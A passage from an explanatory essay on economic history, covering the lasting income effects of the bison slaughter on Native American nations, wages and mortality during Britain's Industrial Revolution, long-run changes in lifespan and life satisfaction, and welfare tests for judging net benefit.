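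The income gap already existed in 1945, the first year with data, and had not narrowed by 2019. Feir and colleagues conclude that differences in farm productivity, self-government and how far the government broke up reservation land cannot explain it. But in the 2022 draft, they also allowed for a wider set of colonial experiences, including when railways arrived, when nations gave up land and whether the government forced separate peoples to share a reservation. The estimated gap then shrank by about a third, and its 95 per cent range just included zero. Losing the bison probably made these nations poorer in the long run, but some of the gap may come from harsher colonial treatment.

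The slaughter of the bison was partly an act of conquest, and the government then blocked many of the ways people might have recovered. Native Americans generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation. Cattle ranching would have suited many former hunters, but officials often resisted it and few hunters could borrow the money to start. The Bureau of Indian Affairs promoted and financed crop farming, which many bison peoples had little experience with.

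Scarce credit may explain part of the lasting damage. In the 2022 draft, men from bison nations that were far from a bank in 1870 were more likely to work in farming in 1930, and less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction, than men from bison nations closer to one. By then the employment gap for bison nations had narrowed from 30 points in 1900 to 10, but much of the work was low-paid farming. Where credit was scarce, people sold or leased land and sold livestock to get by, which left them with fewer assets.

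The evidence that credit affected later income is weaker. Each doubling of the distance to the nearest bank was associated with roughly 10 per cent less income for bison nations in recent decades, beyond any effect on other nations, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Banks may also have opened where business prospects were already better, although the economists compared places equally far from large cities.

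In the Star Tribune's *Nearly 150 years later, the buffalo slaughter hangs over American Indian wealth*, the historian Andrew Isenberg agreed that colonisation had badly damaged Native Americans' health and wealth, but said the economists had overlooked ways people adapted. For example, many soon took part in the economies of small frontier towns, even though they were supposed to be confined to reservations.

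None of these results directly measures meaning. The share of people reporting an occupation, which fell sharply, is perhaps the closest measure of status, but a census-taker in 1900 might not have recorded work that people themselves respected. In a draft, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) tried to get closer to measuring meaning by using death records from 1988. They found higher suicide rates among nations that had lived through the rapid slaughter, but called the results "only suggestive". A single year of deaths more than a century later could reflect many other causes.

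The suicide comparison is not in the main text of the 2022 draft and does not appear to be in the published paper. Maggie Jones, one of the economists, called the psychological impact "an important part of the story that this paper didn't get to tell" (Clark 2023, *Buffalo slaughter left lasting impact on Indigenous peoples, economics study finds*). The team was still investigating that impact at the time.

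### Did the speed of the loss matter?

The 2019 draft also contains the best evidence on whether a sudden loss does more harm than a gradual one. East of the Mississippi and around the edges of the plains, the herds had shrunk over more than a century before the slaughter began. Feir and colleagues used maps of the bison's range in 1730, 1870 and 1889 to work out how much of each nation's territory lost its bison in the slow period and how much in the fast one. Compared with the reservations of nations that had never relied on the bison, average income in 2000 was about 20 per cent lower on those of nations that had lost it gradually and about 40 per cent lower where the loss had been rapid. The height of children born after a rapid loss also fell by 5 to 9 cm relative to that of children in nations with a gradual loss.

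By the 2022 draft, the economists had dropped this comparison and looked only at nations exposed to the rapid slaughter, so the earlier figures are much weaker evidence than the published ones. The size of the height effect depended on how they classified the Sioux and Ojibwe. Similar data from Canada showed no large difference between fast and slow losses, perhaps because the two overlapped too much there.

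The speed of the loss is also hard to separate from how much a nation depended on bison. The nations that lost the bison slowly often lived where herds were thinner and people also hunted deer and other game. A nation that lived almost entirely on bison would have suffered badly even if the herds had taken a century to disappear. The 2019 draft supports this. Among nations that lost the bison rapidly, those that had already been getting more of their food from crops had almost fully recovered their incomes by 2000, although their children had suffered a similar loss of height at the time. A second way to make a living may have mattered as much as time to adjust.

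In the places where farming began, most people kept hunting and gathering for many generations while they learned to grow crops, so each generation could pass on its ideas of skill and honour with small changes. Probably few of them faced a break like the one Lear describes. Foragers who lost their land to migrating farmers may have come closer. Farming spread across Europe at an average of a kilometre a year, so a band could lose a territory 50 km across in two generations. That was still several times slower than the destruction of the bison, and some foragers could move away or marry into farming communities.

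## Who lost and who gained during Britain's Industrial Revolution?

Industrialists gained first, while most British workers gained little until the 1830s, some sixty years after the first major textile machines. Handloom weavers lost about three-quarters of their income. Death rates were much higher in industrial towns than in the countryside, and life expectancy in the larger towns did not improve steadily until the 1870s. Economic historians disagree about how far wages fell behind output, and about whether workers eventually gained because the economy grew or because they won votes, unions and better laws.

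### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's co-author, accused English industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) used that name for the decades when output per worker rose but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) barely did. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

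The pause in wage growth was most complete between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow at all. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half, and recovered only around 1900.

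Allen explains this by a shortage of capital. The new machines could produce far more, but they required investment in mills and engines, and in houses and streets for the workers. Employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen estimates that in 1810 a 10 per cent change in the cost of labour relative to capital would have changed the amount of capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners collected most of the gains.

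Capitalists' profits then ended the shortage of capital. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landlords about 14 per cent of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 per cent of national output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century Britain had enough capital for its new methods, and wages began to grow with output.

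Allen tested the explanation by running a model of the economy with parts of the history removed. Without faster technical progress, the model produced no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, wages nearly kept up with output, because the country did not have to house and equip so many new workers. Population growth held wages down, as Malthus expected, but only while capital was short. After 1860, wages rose even though Britain's population grew as fast as before.

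The model reproduces the timing of the pause well, but Allen set it up to match the actual shares of labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, so only its path between and after those dates is a real test.

### How far did wages fall behind?

Estimates of real wages depend on which workers and prices they include. The 12 per cent figure comes from Charles Feinstein, who divided the average earnings of manual workers by the cost of living. In his own calculations, Allen used Feinstein's earnings data but revised the price index. Gregory Clark, the most optimistic of the main researchers, built a different price index and concluded that workers' incomes grew faster than output.

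Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, objected to historians' usual practice of estimating yearly incomes by multiplying a daily wage by an assumed 250 days of work. They collected 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, from 1260 to 1850, and added the value of the board and lodging that many received. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Feinstein's earnings estimates but adjusted them for the prices of what Britain produced rather than the prices of what workers bought.

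| Estimate | What it measures | Rise, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Average manual earnings, adjusted for the cost of living | 12 per cent |
| Allen | The same earnings, with a revised cost-of-living index | 18 per cent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Yearly earnings of unskilled men, including board and lodging | 35 per cent |
| Crafts | Feinstein's earnings, adjusted for the price of British output | 44 per cent |
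| Clark | Average wages, with a different cost-of-living index | 47 per cent |

Crafts also corrects Allen's figure for the growth in output per worker. Allen's own method gives a rise of 39 per cent over these years, not 46, and newer data give 38.

Humphries and Weisdorf's figure is a good guide to what a man could buy but a poor one to how well his time was paid. By comparing yearly with daily pay, they estimate that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Someone who earns a third more by working a third more days is paid no more per day. Their method assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily work, so that both paid about the same per day.

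Crafts's 44 per cent doesn't measure living standards. Suppose a mill owner pays a worker 10 shillings a week, and the price of cloth halves while the price of bread stays the same. The worker can buy no more bread, but the wage now costs the owner twice as much cloth. The worker's standard of living depends on the price of bread. The labour share depends on the price of output:

labour share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

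If wages rise by 18 per cent and output per worker by 46 per cent, the labour share falls to 1.18 ÷ 1.46, or 81 per cent of its old level, so a share of 60 per cent becomes about 48. On Crafts's figures, wages rose by 44 per cent and output per worker by 38 per cent, so the share rises slightly. He puts it at 61 per cent in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 9 per cent.

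Allen's later work supports Crafts here. Using tables of each social class and its income drawn up at the time, Allen estimated the labour share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. The share therefore probably fell much less than he first thought, if it fell at all.

Workers' living standards still lagged behind output per worker. Even on Crafts's figures, output per worker was 44 per cent higher in 1840 than in 1770, while manual workers' earnings bought only 27 per cent more. Foreign customers got some of the difference, since the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 per cent relative to its imports between 1801 and 1840.

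But Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did too. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by only 16 per cent and real earnings by 12 per cent. Before 1830 steam power added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. The population was also growing by 1.1 per cent a year. Crafts calculates that if the economy had responded as it did in earlier centuries, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. A rise of 12 per cent looks good by comparison, provided the population would have grown as fast without industry.

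The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, calls this period "a half century of harm" and writes that the typical person born as the new technology took off had stopped working before it brought any gains. "Harm" fairly describes what happened in some towns and trades, but it is too strong a word for average pay, which rose slowly in every series above.

### Death in the towns

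Between 1838 and 1844, 274 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday in Manchester died before their fifth, compared with 81 in the district around Ash, a farming parish in Kent (Davenport 2020, *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*). A family that moved to Manchester for work might earn more, but the risk of losing a small child was more than three times as high there as around Ash.

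England had deadlier towns before it industrialised. In the middle of the eighteenth century, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died in their first year, compared with about 235 in Liverpool and Manchester around 1840. Life expectancy in England rose in the first decades of industrialisation, partly because doctors learned to control smallpox. It then stopped rising from about 1820 until the 1870s, as more people moved to towns.

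Researchers disagree about whether the towns themselves got worse. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's largest towns was 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They argued that conditions deteriorated in fast-growing industrial towns, and Szreter blamed local governments for refusing to spend money on sanitation. Davenport objects that their figures depend entirely on Glasgow for the 1830s and on Liverpool and Manchester for the 1840s. Deaths among children aged one to four also rose in rural parishes and market towns in the 1830s, and stayed high until about 1870. Davenport thinks a more dangerous form of scarlet fever was largely responsible.

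Szreter and Mooney replied in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2020) that scarlet fever had little recorded effect until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s, at least a decade too late. Davenport answered in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021) that there is still no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy. National registration of deaths began only in 1837, so the records may never be enough to settle this. Both sides agree that more young children were dying by the 1840s than a generation earlier, and that lasting improvement came only in the 1870s.

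Evidence about height is weaker. Most of it comes from army records, which suggest that average height fell among recruits born between about the 1820s and 1850. But the army relied on volunteers. When other jobs paid well, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could get shorter even if the population did not.

### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first made weavers richer. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 hours by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). In the trade's best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 old pence)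 for a four-day week.

Weavers' average weekly earnings had fallen to 240 pence by 1806, 99 by 1820 and 75 by 1830. Factory workers in the cotton industry earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820. A parliamentary committee estimated that the amount of food a weaver's weekly income could buy fell by more than 60 per cent between about 1800 and the early 1820s. Weavers had petitioned for the inquiry and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. By the 1830s many weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

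Weavers' average pay was 240 pence in 1806, had fallen by more than half by 1820, and reached 75 pence in 1830, when a boy who had started weaving at 15 in 1800 was 45. The trade had more than 200,000 weavers in the early 1830s but 43,000 by 1850. The collapse took about half a century, longer than most working lives, and those who stayed in the trade never recovered what they had lost.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' pay on the power loom, which wove cloth in factories. The power loom explains why pay never recovered, but probably not why it began to fall around 1800. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and a few years earlier they had hardly been faster than handlooms. The number of weavers had more than doubled by 1820, so competition among them probably caused much of the early fall. Power looms then spread, from about 14,000 in 1820 to at least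 100,000 by 1833, and by the mid-1820s each could do the work of seven or more handlooms.

### Did the protesters want higher wages or more control?

The Luddites, the most famous protesters, were mostly stocking makers and cloth finishers rather than cotton weavers. They broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England, mainly between 1811 and 1813, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they were framework knitters, who made stockings on a machine that was already more than two centuries old. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or hurt the trade's reputation by selling shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire they were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth, and they did attack machines that could replace them. Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

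The knitters' complaints concerned both pay and standing. Apprenticeship kept wages up by limiting the number of workers, and it also marked a man as a craftsman. As early as 1780, cotton spinners had complained to a parliamentary committee about who owned the machines. They said that the jennies, small spinning machines that people could use at home, were "in the Hands of the Poor", and that the new patent machines generally belonged to the rich.

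The weavers first asked Parliament to help with wages. When it did nothing, more of them demanded the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Weavers stood to lose much of their independence by moving into factories. They chose their own hours, worked at home with their families, and sold cloth rather than their labour. Factory hands worked long, fixed hours under close supervision, and mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that going into a mill meant falling "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'". The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that tens of thousands of weavers accepted starvation wages because they found factory life intolerable.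 In 1820 a factory worker earned 124 pence a week and a weaver 99, so a weaver who turned down a factory job gave up about a fifth of the factory wage.

But few weavers could have moved into factories. In 1820, cotton factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs, while there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Factory owners also preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The number of handloom weavers grew by about 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, while pay was collapsing. The newcomers had never had a weaver's independence to defend, and they presumably joined because they could find nothing better.

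The spinners' experience suggests that work and pay mattered a great deal. They rioted against machines in 1779 but then stopped, even though spinning kept moving into factories, because people who lost spinning work could take up weaving. Weaving offered independence as well as good money, however, so we cannot separate the two motives in this case either. Many weavers clearly valued their independence, but there is no evidence that they valued it as much as their wages. Unlike the Crow after the bison were gone, the weavers could still say what a good life would be and knew whom to ask for it.

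### Why workers eventually gained

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was probably the reason, and they use his later view to explain why productivity and wages can diverge.

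Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, not how much the average worker produces. Suppose ten weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day, and an eleventh would make another 10. The owner then installs power looms that together make 300 metres a day with five people to mind them. Output per worker rises from 10 metres to 60, but a sixth worker would add almost nothing. The owner can dismiss half the workforce and has no reason to raise anyone's pay.

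Workers can still gain if the machines create work elsewhere. Mechanised spinning created work for weavers, but the power loom did not create work on the same scale for anyone, because machines had already taken over spinning. More lasting gains came when new technology created new kinds of work. From the 1830s, railways and heavy industry needed people to design, build, run and repair machines, and to keep the accounts. Acemoglu and Johnson think such work became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts reports an earlier start, with lower-middle-class families, who did much of this new work, rising from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

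New tasks make workers more valuable, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers also need bargaining power to share in the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and for much of the early Industrial Revolution it was illegal for workers to bargain together. Cotton factory workers saw little increase in real pay between about 1820 and 1850, although cotton was one of the country's most innovative industries. Later in the century more men gained the vote and unions won the right to negotiate. Acemoglu and Johnson expect new tasks and bargaining power to determine whether workers share the gains from AI too.

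Allen's model is the best support for the rival view that growth alone was enough to raise wages. It contains no unions, elections or factory laws, yet wages in it start to rise at about the time they did in Britain, once enough capital has accumulated. Real wages were also rising steadily by the late 1830s, long before most working men in the towns could vote (1867) or unions had secure legal status (1871). Crafts's figures support this view too, because if the labour share hardly changed, stronger unions had no great loss to reverse.

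The model cannot show that bargaining was unimportant, because it assumes that workers always earn what one more worker would add to output. Allen acknowledges that emigration to North America and Australia also helped raise wages by giving workers somewhere else to go. Growth probably explains most of the rise in average pay between 1840 and 1870. Unions and votes may have mattered more later, when wages grew faster than output.

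Growth explains less about working conditions. Factory owners kept hiring children, who were cheap, until Parliament intervened. It banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Literacy and school attendance hardly rose during the Industrial Revolution, and the state began to provide elementary schools across England and Wales only after 1870.

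Real earnings in Britain rose by about 35 per cent between 1830 and 1860, but in Liverpool 303 of every 1,000 one-year-olds still died before the age of five in the 1860s, compared with 301 around 1840. Manchester's figure fell only from 274 to 242. By the 1890s Liverpool's had fallen to 212 and Manchester's to 178. According to the Cato Institute, economists traditionally credited the long fall in death rates to higher incomes and better food, but the delay in these cities suggests that higher incomes alone did not quickly reduce child deaths.

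Szreter and Mooney credit this later improvement to public health measures, which towns began to take seriously in the late 1860s. The timing fits their explanation, and a family on a street without sewers could not fix that by earning a little more. But scarlet fever was becoming less deadly in the same decades. If Davenport is right, some of the children who survived after 1870 did so mainly because the disease itself had changed, rather than because of higher wages or public health reform.

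## How much better did life become in the long run?

People today live much longer than foragers or pre-industrial farmers did, have much higher incomes and rarely lose a child. Almost all of these gains came in the past 200 years or so, after roughly 470 generations of farming. It is less clear that people have become more satisfied with their lives, because some very poor communities report as much satisfaction as the richest countries. There is no evidence that people's lives feel more meaningful than they used to.

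### Child deaths and length of life

Nobody recorded births and deaths among ancient foragers, so researchers have to rely on recent ones. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, gathered data on five foraging peoples who had little or no access to modern medicine: the Hadza, the !Kung, the Agta, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. On average, 57 per cent of their children reached the age of 15. In every country today at least 85 per cent do, and in rich countries more than 99 per cent, according to Karnofsky, in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*

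| | Foragers (five recent peoples) | Sweden, 1751–59 | Recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who reach 15 | 57 per cent (range 45 to 66) | 60 per cent | At least 85 per cent in every country |
| Life expectancy at birth | 21 to 37 years | 34 years | 66 years worldwide in 2000–05 |
| Most common age of death among adults | 68 to 76 (four peoples) | 72 | 85 in the United States in 2002 |

The worldwide figure of 66 years comes from the United Nations and has risen since. At the time, national figures ranged from 39 years in Zambia to 82 in Japan.

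Life expectancy can be about 30 even when most adults live well past that age, because deaths in childhood lower the average. If 43 of every 100 babies die at an average age of 3 and the other 57 live to an average of 53, the average for all 100 is about 31. Among Gurven and Kaplan's foragers, only about 36 per cent of newborns reached 45, but those who did could expect to live another 21 years.

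The numbers behind these estimates are small. Those for the Hadza rest on 125 deaths. To smooth the data, Gurven and Kaplan fitted a formula for the risk of dying at age x:

risk = a₁ × e^(−b₁x) + a₂ + a₃ × e^(b₃x)

The first term is the risk of dying in infancy, which falls as a child grows. The second is a constant risk from the surroundings, such as accidents, and the third is ageing. In the data, the yearly risk of death falls to about 1 per cent by the age of 10, then rises to 2 per cent at about 40 and about 8 per cent by 70. The most common age of death in the table comes from this fitted curve, so it is less certain than the share of children who survived.

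Estimates of child deaths vary too. In *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, Volk and Atkinson (2013) estimated from data on 20 foraging and 43 historical populations that 27 per cent of babies died in their first year and 47.5 per cent of children died before puberty. Karnofsky's simple average of figures for recent foragers is lower, at 20 per cent in the first year and 35 per cent before age 15.

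Recent foragers may also have lived longer or shorter lives than ancient ones. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the Hiwi, who often died by violence, may be a better guide to the distant past than the more famous groups, whose members mostly died of disease. Life expectancy at birth among the Hiwi was 27.

Farming made little difference to any of this for a very long time. Swedes in the 1750s lived about as long as the Hadza, though people had farmed in Sweden for thousands of years. Among recent peoples who grow crops but still hunt and gather, Gurven and Kaplan found that 64 per cent of children reached 15, slightly more than among foragers. Life expectancy in these groups ranged from 21 years in one sample of the Yanomamo, in the Amazon, to 42 among the Tsimane. The gaps within each way of life are much larger than the gap between them, so these figures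 can't show whether the first farmers died younger than foragers.

### How long the gains took

Farming began around 10,000 BC, and sustained improvement in people's lives began around AD 1800. The gap is 11,800 years, or about 470 generations of 25 years each. Where people first domesticated plants only 4,000 years ago, it is about 150 generations. For children in Britain's industrial cities, improvement did not begin until the 1870s, some three generations after 1800. About nine generations have lived since 1800.

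The losses may not have lasted as long as the gains took to arrive. Europeans, for example, had regained their earlier height by the Bronze Age, though partly through migration. Most of the 470 generations probably had about the same chances of survival as foragers.

When gains came, they could come quickly and without farming as a first step. Gurven and Kaplan compared the same peoples before and after they settled or came into regular contact with outsiders. Life expectancy rose from 37 years in the forest to 50 on reservations among the Ache, and from 36 to 50 among the !Kung. But about 40 per cent of the Ache died of new diseases within a decade of contact. The Agta made no lasting gain, since those who became peasants had a life expectancy of 21, the same as when they foraged. Gurven and Kaplan credit much of the worldwide rise in life expectancy to sanitation, nutrition and public health.

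Income is harder to compare, because foragers and subsistence farmers eat most of what they produce rather than selling it. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 33 rural communities in the tropics that put a price on everything people grew, gathered and earned. The total came to about $2,200 per adult a year in 2018 prices, of which only about $600 was cash from wages and business. Income per head in the richest countries is above $40,000, at least eighteen times as much. These communities trade and own manufactured goods, so they are only a rough guide to the past. But the Malthusian trap kept most people poor until industry arrived, and in the long-run series that Karnofsky found, income per head rises only slightly before 1700.

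Karnofsky's *Has Life Gotten Better?* tries to assess quality of life across all of human history. He finds that too little of the usual evidence of progress goes back far enough. Of 73 charts in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues that the world has improved, only six start before 1700. Karnofsky's impression is that life became noticeably worse when farming began, though he isn't confident of this. He thinks it very unclear what happened between then and the Industrial Revolution, after which life improved rapidly to its highest point so far. He warns against treating this as proof that technology reliably makes life better, since the improvement is mostly confined to the last few hundred years.

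Karnofsky also drew a chart of average quality of life over 300,000 years. It mostly plots the logarithm of world income per head, but it counts incomes before farming as four times what they were, because he thinks most people then lived in mobile and fairly equal bands. He admits that this number is somewhat arbitrary, and says he wanted foragers to stay "solidly below" people today because that is his view. The chart therefore illustrates his judgement and adds no evidence for it. He also assumes that people's lives improve with the logarithm of their income, a relationship that researchers have tested only on living people.

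### Are richer people more satisfied?

The best-known test is by Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*. They used surveys that the polling company Gallup ran in 155 countries between 2008 and 2012. Gallup asked people to imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say where they stood. The countries' averages lie close to a straight line:

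satisfaction = α + β × ln(income per head)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and α is a constant. Satisfaction is in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the same country typically differ. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate β at 0.33.

Because of the logarithm, equal percentage gains in income count equally. If a poor country's income per head doubles from $1,000 to $2,000, satisfaction rises by 0.33 × ln(2), or about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of their country's ranking to above roughly 59 per cent of its people. A rich country that goes from $20,000 to $40,000 gains the same 0.23. But an extra $1,000 in the rich country adds only 0.33 × ln(1.05), or 0.016, about a fourteenth of what it adds in the poor one.

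British real wages rose about two-and-a-half-fold between 1780 and 1900. By this formula, a rise that large would add 0.3 standard deviations. That assumes people in 1780 judged their lives as people do now, which nobody can check.

Stevenson and Wolfers found no income above which money stops mattering, although some economists had argued that it does once people have met their basic needs. The line was steeper above $15,000 a head than below it, with a slope of 0.67 against 0.25. However, Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction clearly rose with income up to about $15,000 and then flattened. They removed the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as culture, which might make a country both rich and satisfied.

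Their approach comes closer to the historical question of whether people become more satisfied as their own country grows richer. Stevenson and Wolfers say their other work also finds that people do. In the United States, however, more people have said they are "not too happy" and fewer "very happy" since the early 1990s, although the country has grown richer. Stevenson blames this partly on unequal income growth and partly on loneliness. The average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

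### Satisfaction without much money

Galbraith and colleagues looked for people such polls tend to miss. They interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, all in rural communities that depended heavily on nature for their living. Only 64 per cent of households received any cash during the study, so the team estimated incomes from the value of things people had bought, such as motorbikes and cooking pots. At most sites the estimate was below $1,000 per person a year.

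Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala, and four sites were above 8. In the Gallup figures, no country with an income per head under $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

Part of this gap comes from the wording. Galbraith's team asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, whereas Gallup asked about the ladder. In countries where pollsters have used both questions, the satisfaction question gets higher answers, by a full point in the latest comparison. Subtracting that point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above every poor country in the Gallup data, though the wording may matter more at low incomes.

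Richer people at the 19 sites did tend to be more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Mongolians in China's Ordos Desert, whose households owned goods worth about $32,000 on average, rated their lives at 5.3, while the Guatemalan farmers had about $3,500 and rated theirs at 8.6. The researchers do not know why, but Galbraith suggested in McGill University's *Survey of people living in small, rural communities around the world* that family, spirituality and closeness to nature might matter.

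This is weak evidence that foragers were happy, because few if any of these people are foragers. The wider project chose places where people lived by farming, fishing, herding or foraging (Reyes-García, Álvarez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023, *Local indicators of climate change impacts described by indigenous peoples*). Galbraith and colleagues don't say how many of the 19 fall into each group, but none is a people known for living mainly by hunting and gathering. The nearest are probably the Tsimane, who averaged 6.3. Fishing people on Mafia Island, Tanzania, averaged 5.5. If anything, the study is better evidence that poor farmers can be satisfied, which counts against Harari's claim that farming made life less satisfying.

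One survey covers people who actually live by foraging. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) asked 145 Hadza and 156 Poles four questions about happiness. The Hadza averaged 5.83 out of 7, well above the Poles and above published averages for twelve other countries, including the United States at 5.62. Older people were less happy than younger ones among the Poles but not among the Hadza.

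In *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky finds no fault with the study but doubts that its result would survive more research. The study covers only one foraging society, and he suspects that the Hadza understood the questions, or what the interviewers wanted from them, differently from the Poles. His suspicion has some statistical support, since the four questions did not work in quite the same way in the two groups. The researchers also found participants by having people recruit others, which can over-represent sociable people.

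All these surveys leave out the people who died. If 43 per cent of Hadza children die before they turn 15, a survey of Hadza adults covers only the survivors. Adults in a society could therefore be happier than adults in Poland even if that society were a worse place to be born.

### Meaning is higher in poor countries

Life satisfaction and meaning can move in opposite directions. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) used a Gallup survey in which people in 132 countries reported whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. Countries where fewer people reported meaning also had higher suicide rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer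 Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

Religion seems to explain much of the difference. People in poor countries are more religious, and once Oishi and Diener took this into account, the link between poverty and meaning disappeared. Differences in education, birth rates and individualism did not explain the role of religion. They argue that religion connects daily hardship to something larger.

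*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research review, reports that individuals who see more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied, even though the two measures have a correlation of −0.33 across countries. Both can be true if people turn to religion to cope with bad conditions. The most religious people in a poor country may be its happiest, while the country as a whole is more religious and less happy than a rich one.

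The comparison also doesn't show that growing richer reduces a country's sense of meaning, because Oishi and Diener did not follow any country over time, and poor countries today differ from what rich countries were like two centuries ago. But the comparison does make it hard to argue that higher incomes bring more meaning. Stevenson reports that other measures, such as whether people felt proud of something they had done the day before, also have little relation to a country's income.

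The relation may differ within a country. In 2024 the Japanese government asked people to rate their *ikigai*, or sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported more of it, but the link with income was weaker than for life satisfaction, and taking part in volunteering and community activities mattered much more. No comparable data exist for foragers. Karnofsky's table comparing their lives with life in rich countries has entries for hunger, health and violence, but lists meaning, friendship and freedom as "Unknown".

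## Can gains to later generations make up for harm to earlier ones?

Whether later gains can make up for earlier harm depends on the ethical rule used, so historical evidence alone cannot show whether farming brought a net benefit. If we add up the welfare of everyone who has lived, farming comes out far ahead. If we compare average welfare, it comes out behind for as long as farmers lived worse than foragers. If we count only people who would have existed anyway, almost all the later gains are excluded. The people with the clearest complaint are those already alive when such a change reached them, like foragers who lost their land and weavers who lost their trade.

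### Five tests of net benefit

Suppose 5 million foragers each have a welfare of 10, where welfare is how good a life is for the person living it and 0 is a life no better than no life at all. Two or three thousand years later, 50 million farmers live in their place, each with a welfare of 6. These numbers are invented, and in many places the evidence on early farmers' health is consistent with a smaller drop.

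| Test | Question | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Is somebody better off and nobody worse off? | Fails if any forager lost out |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Could the winners compensate the losers and still be better off? | Depends on who gained at the time |
| Total welfare | Is the sum higher? | Passes, with 300 million against 50 million |
| Average welfare | Is the average higher? | Fails, with 6 against 10 |
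| People who exist anyway | Are those people better off? | Fails if the foragers lost out, and the farmers do not count |

A change passes the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. The test therefore avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. A forager family's decision to grow a little grain beside its hunting might have passed, since the family ate better and took nothing from its neighbours. The shift to farming as a whole could not have passed, because farmers pushed foragers off good land. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, points out that almost no change affecting many people leaves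 all of them unharmed.

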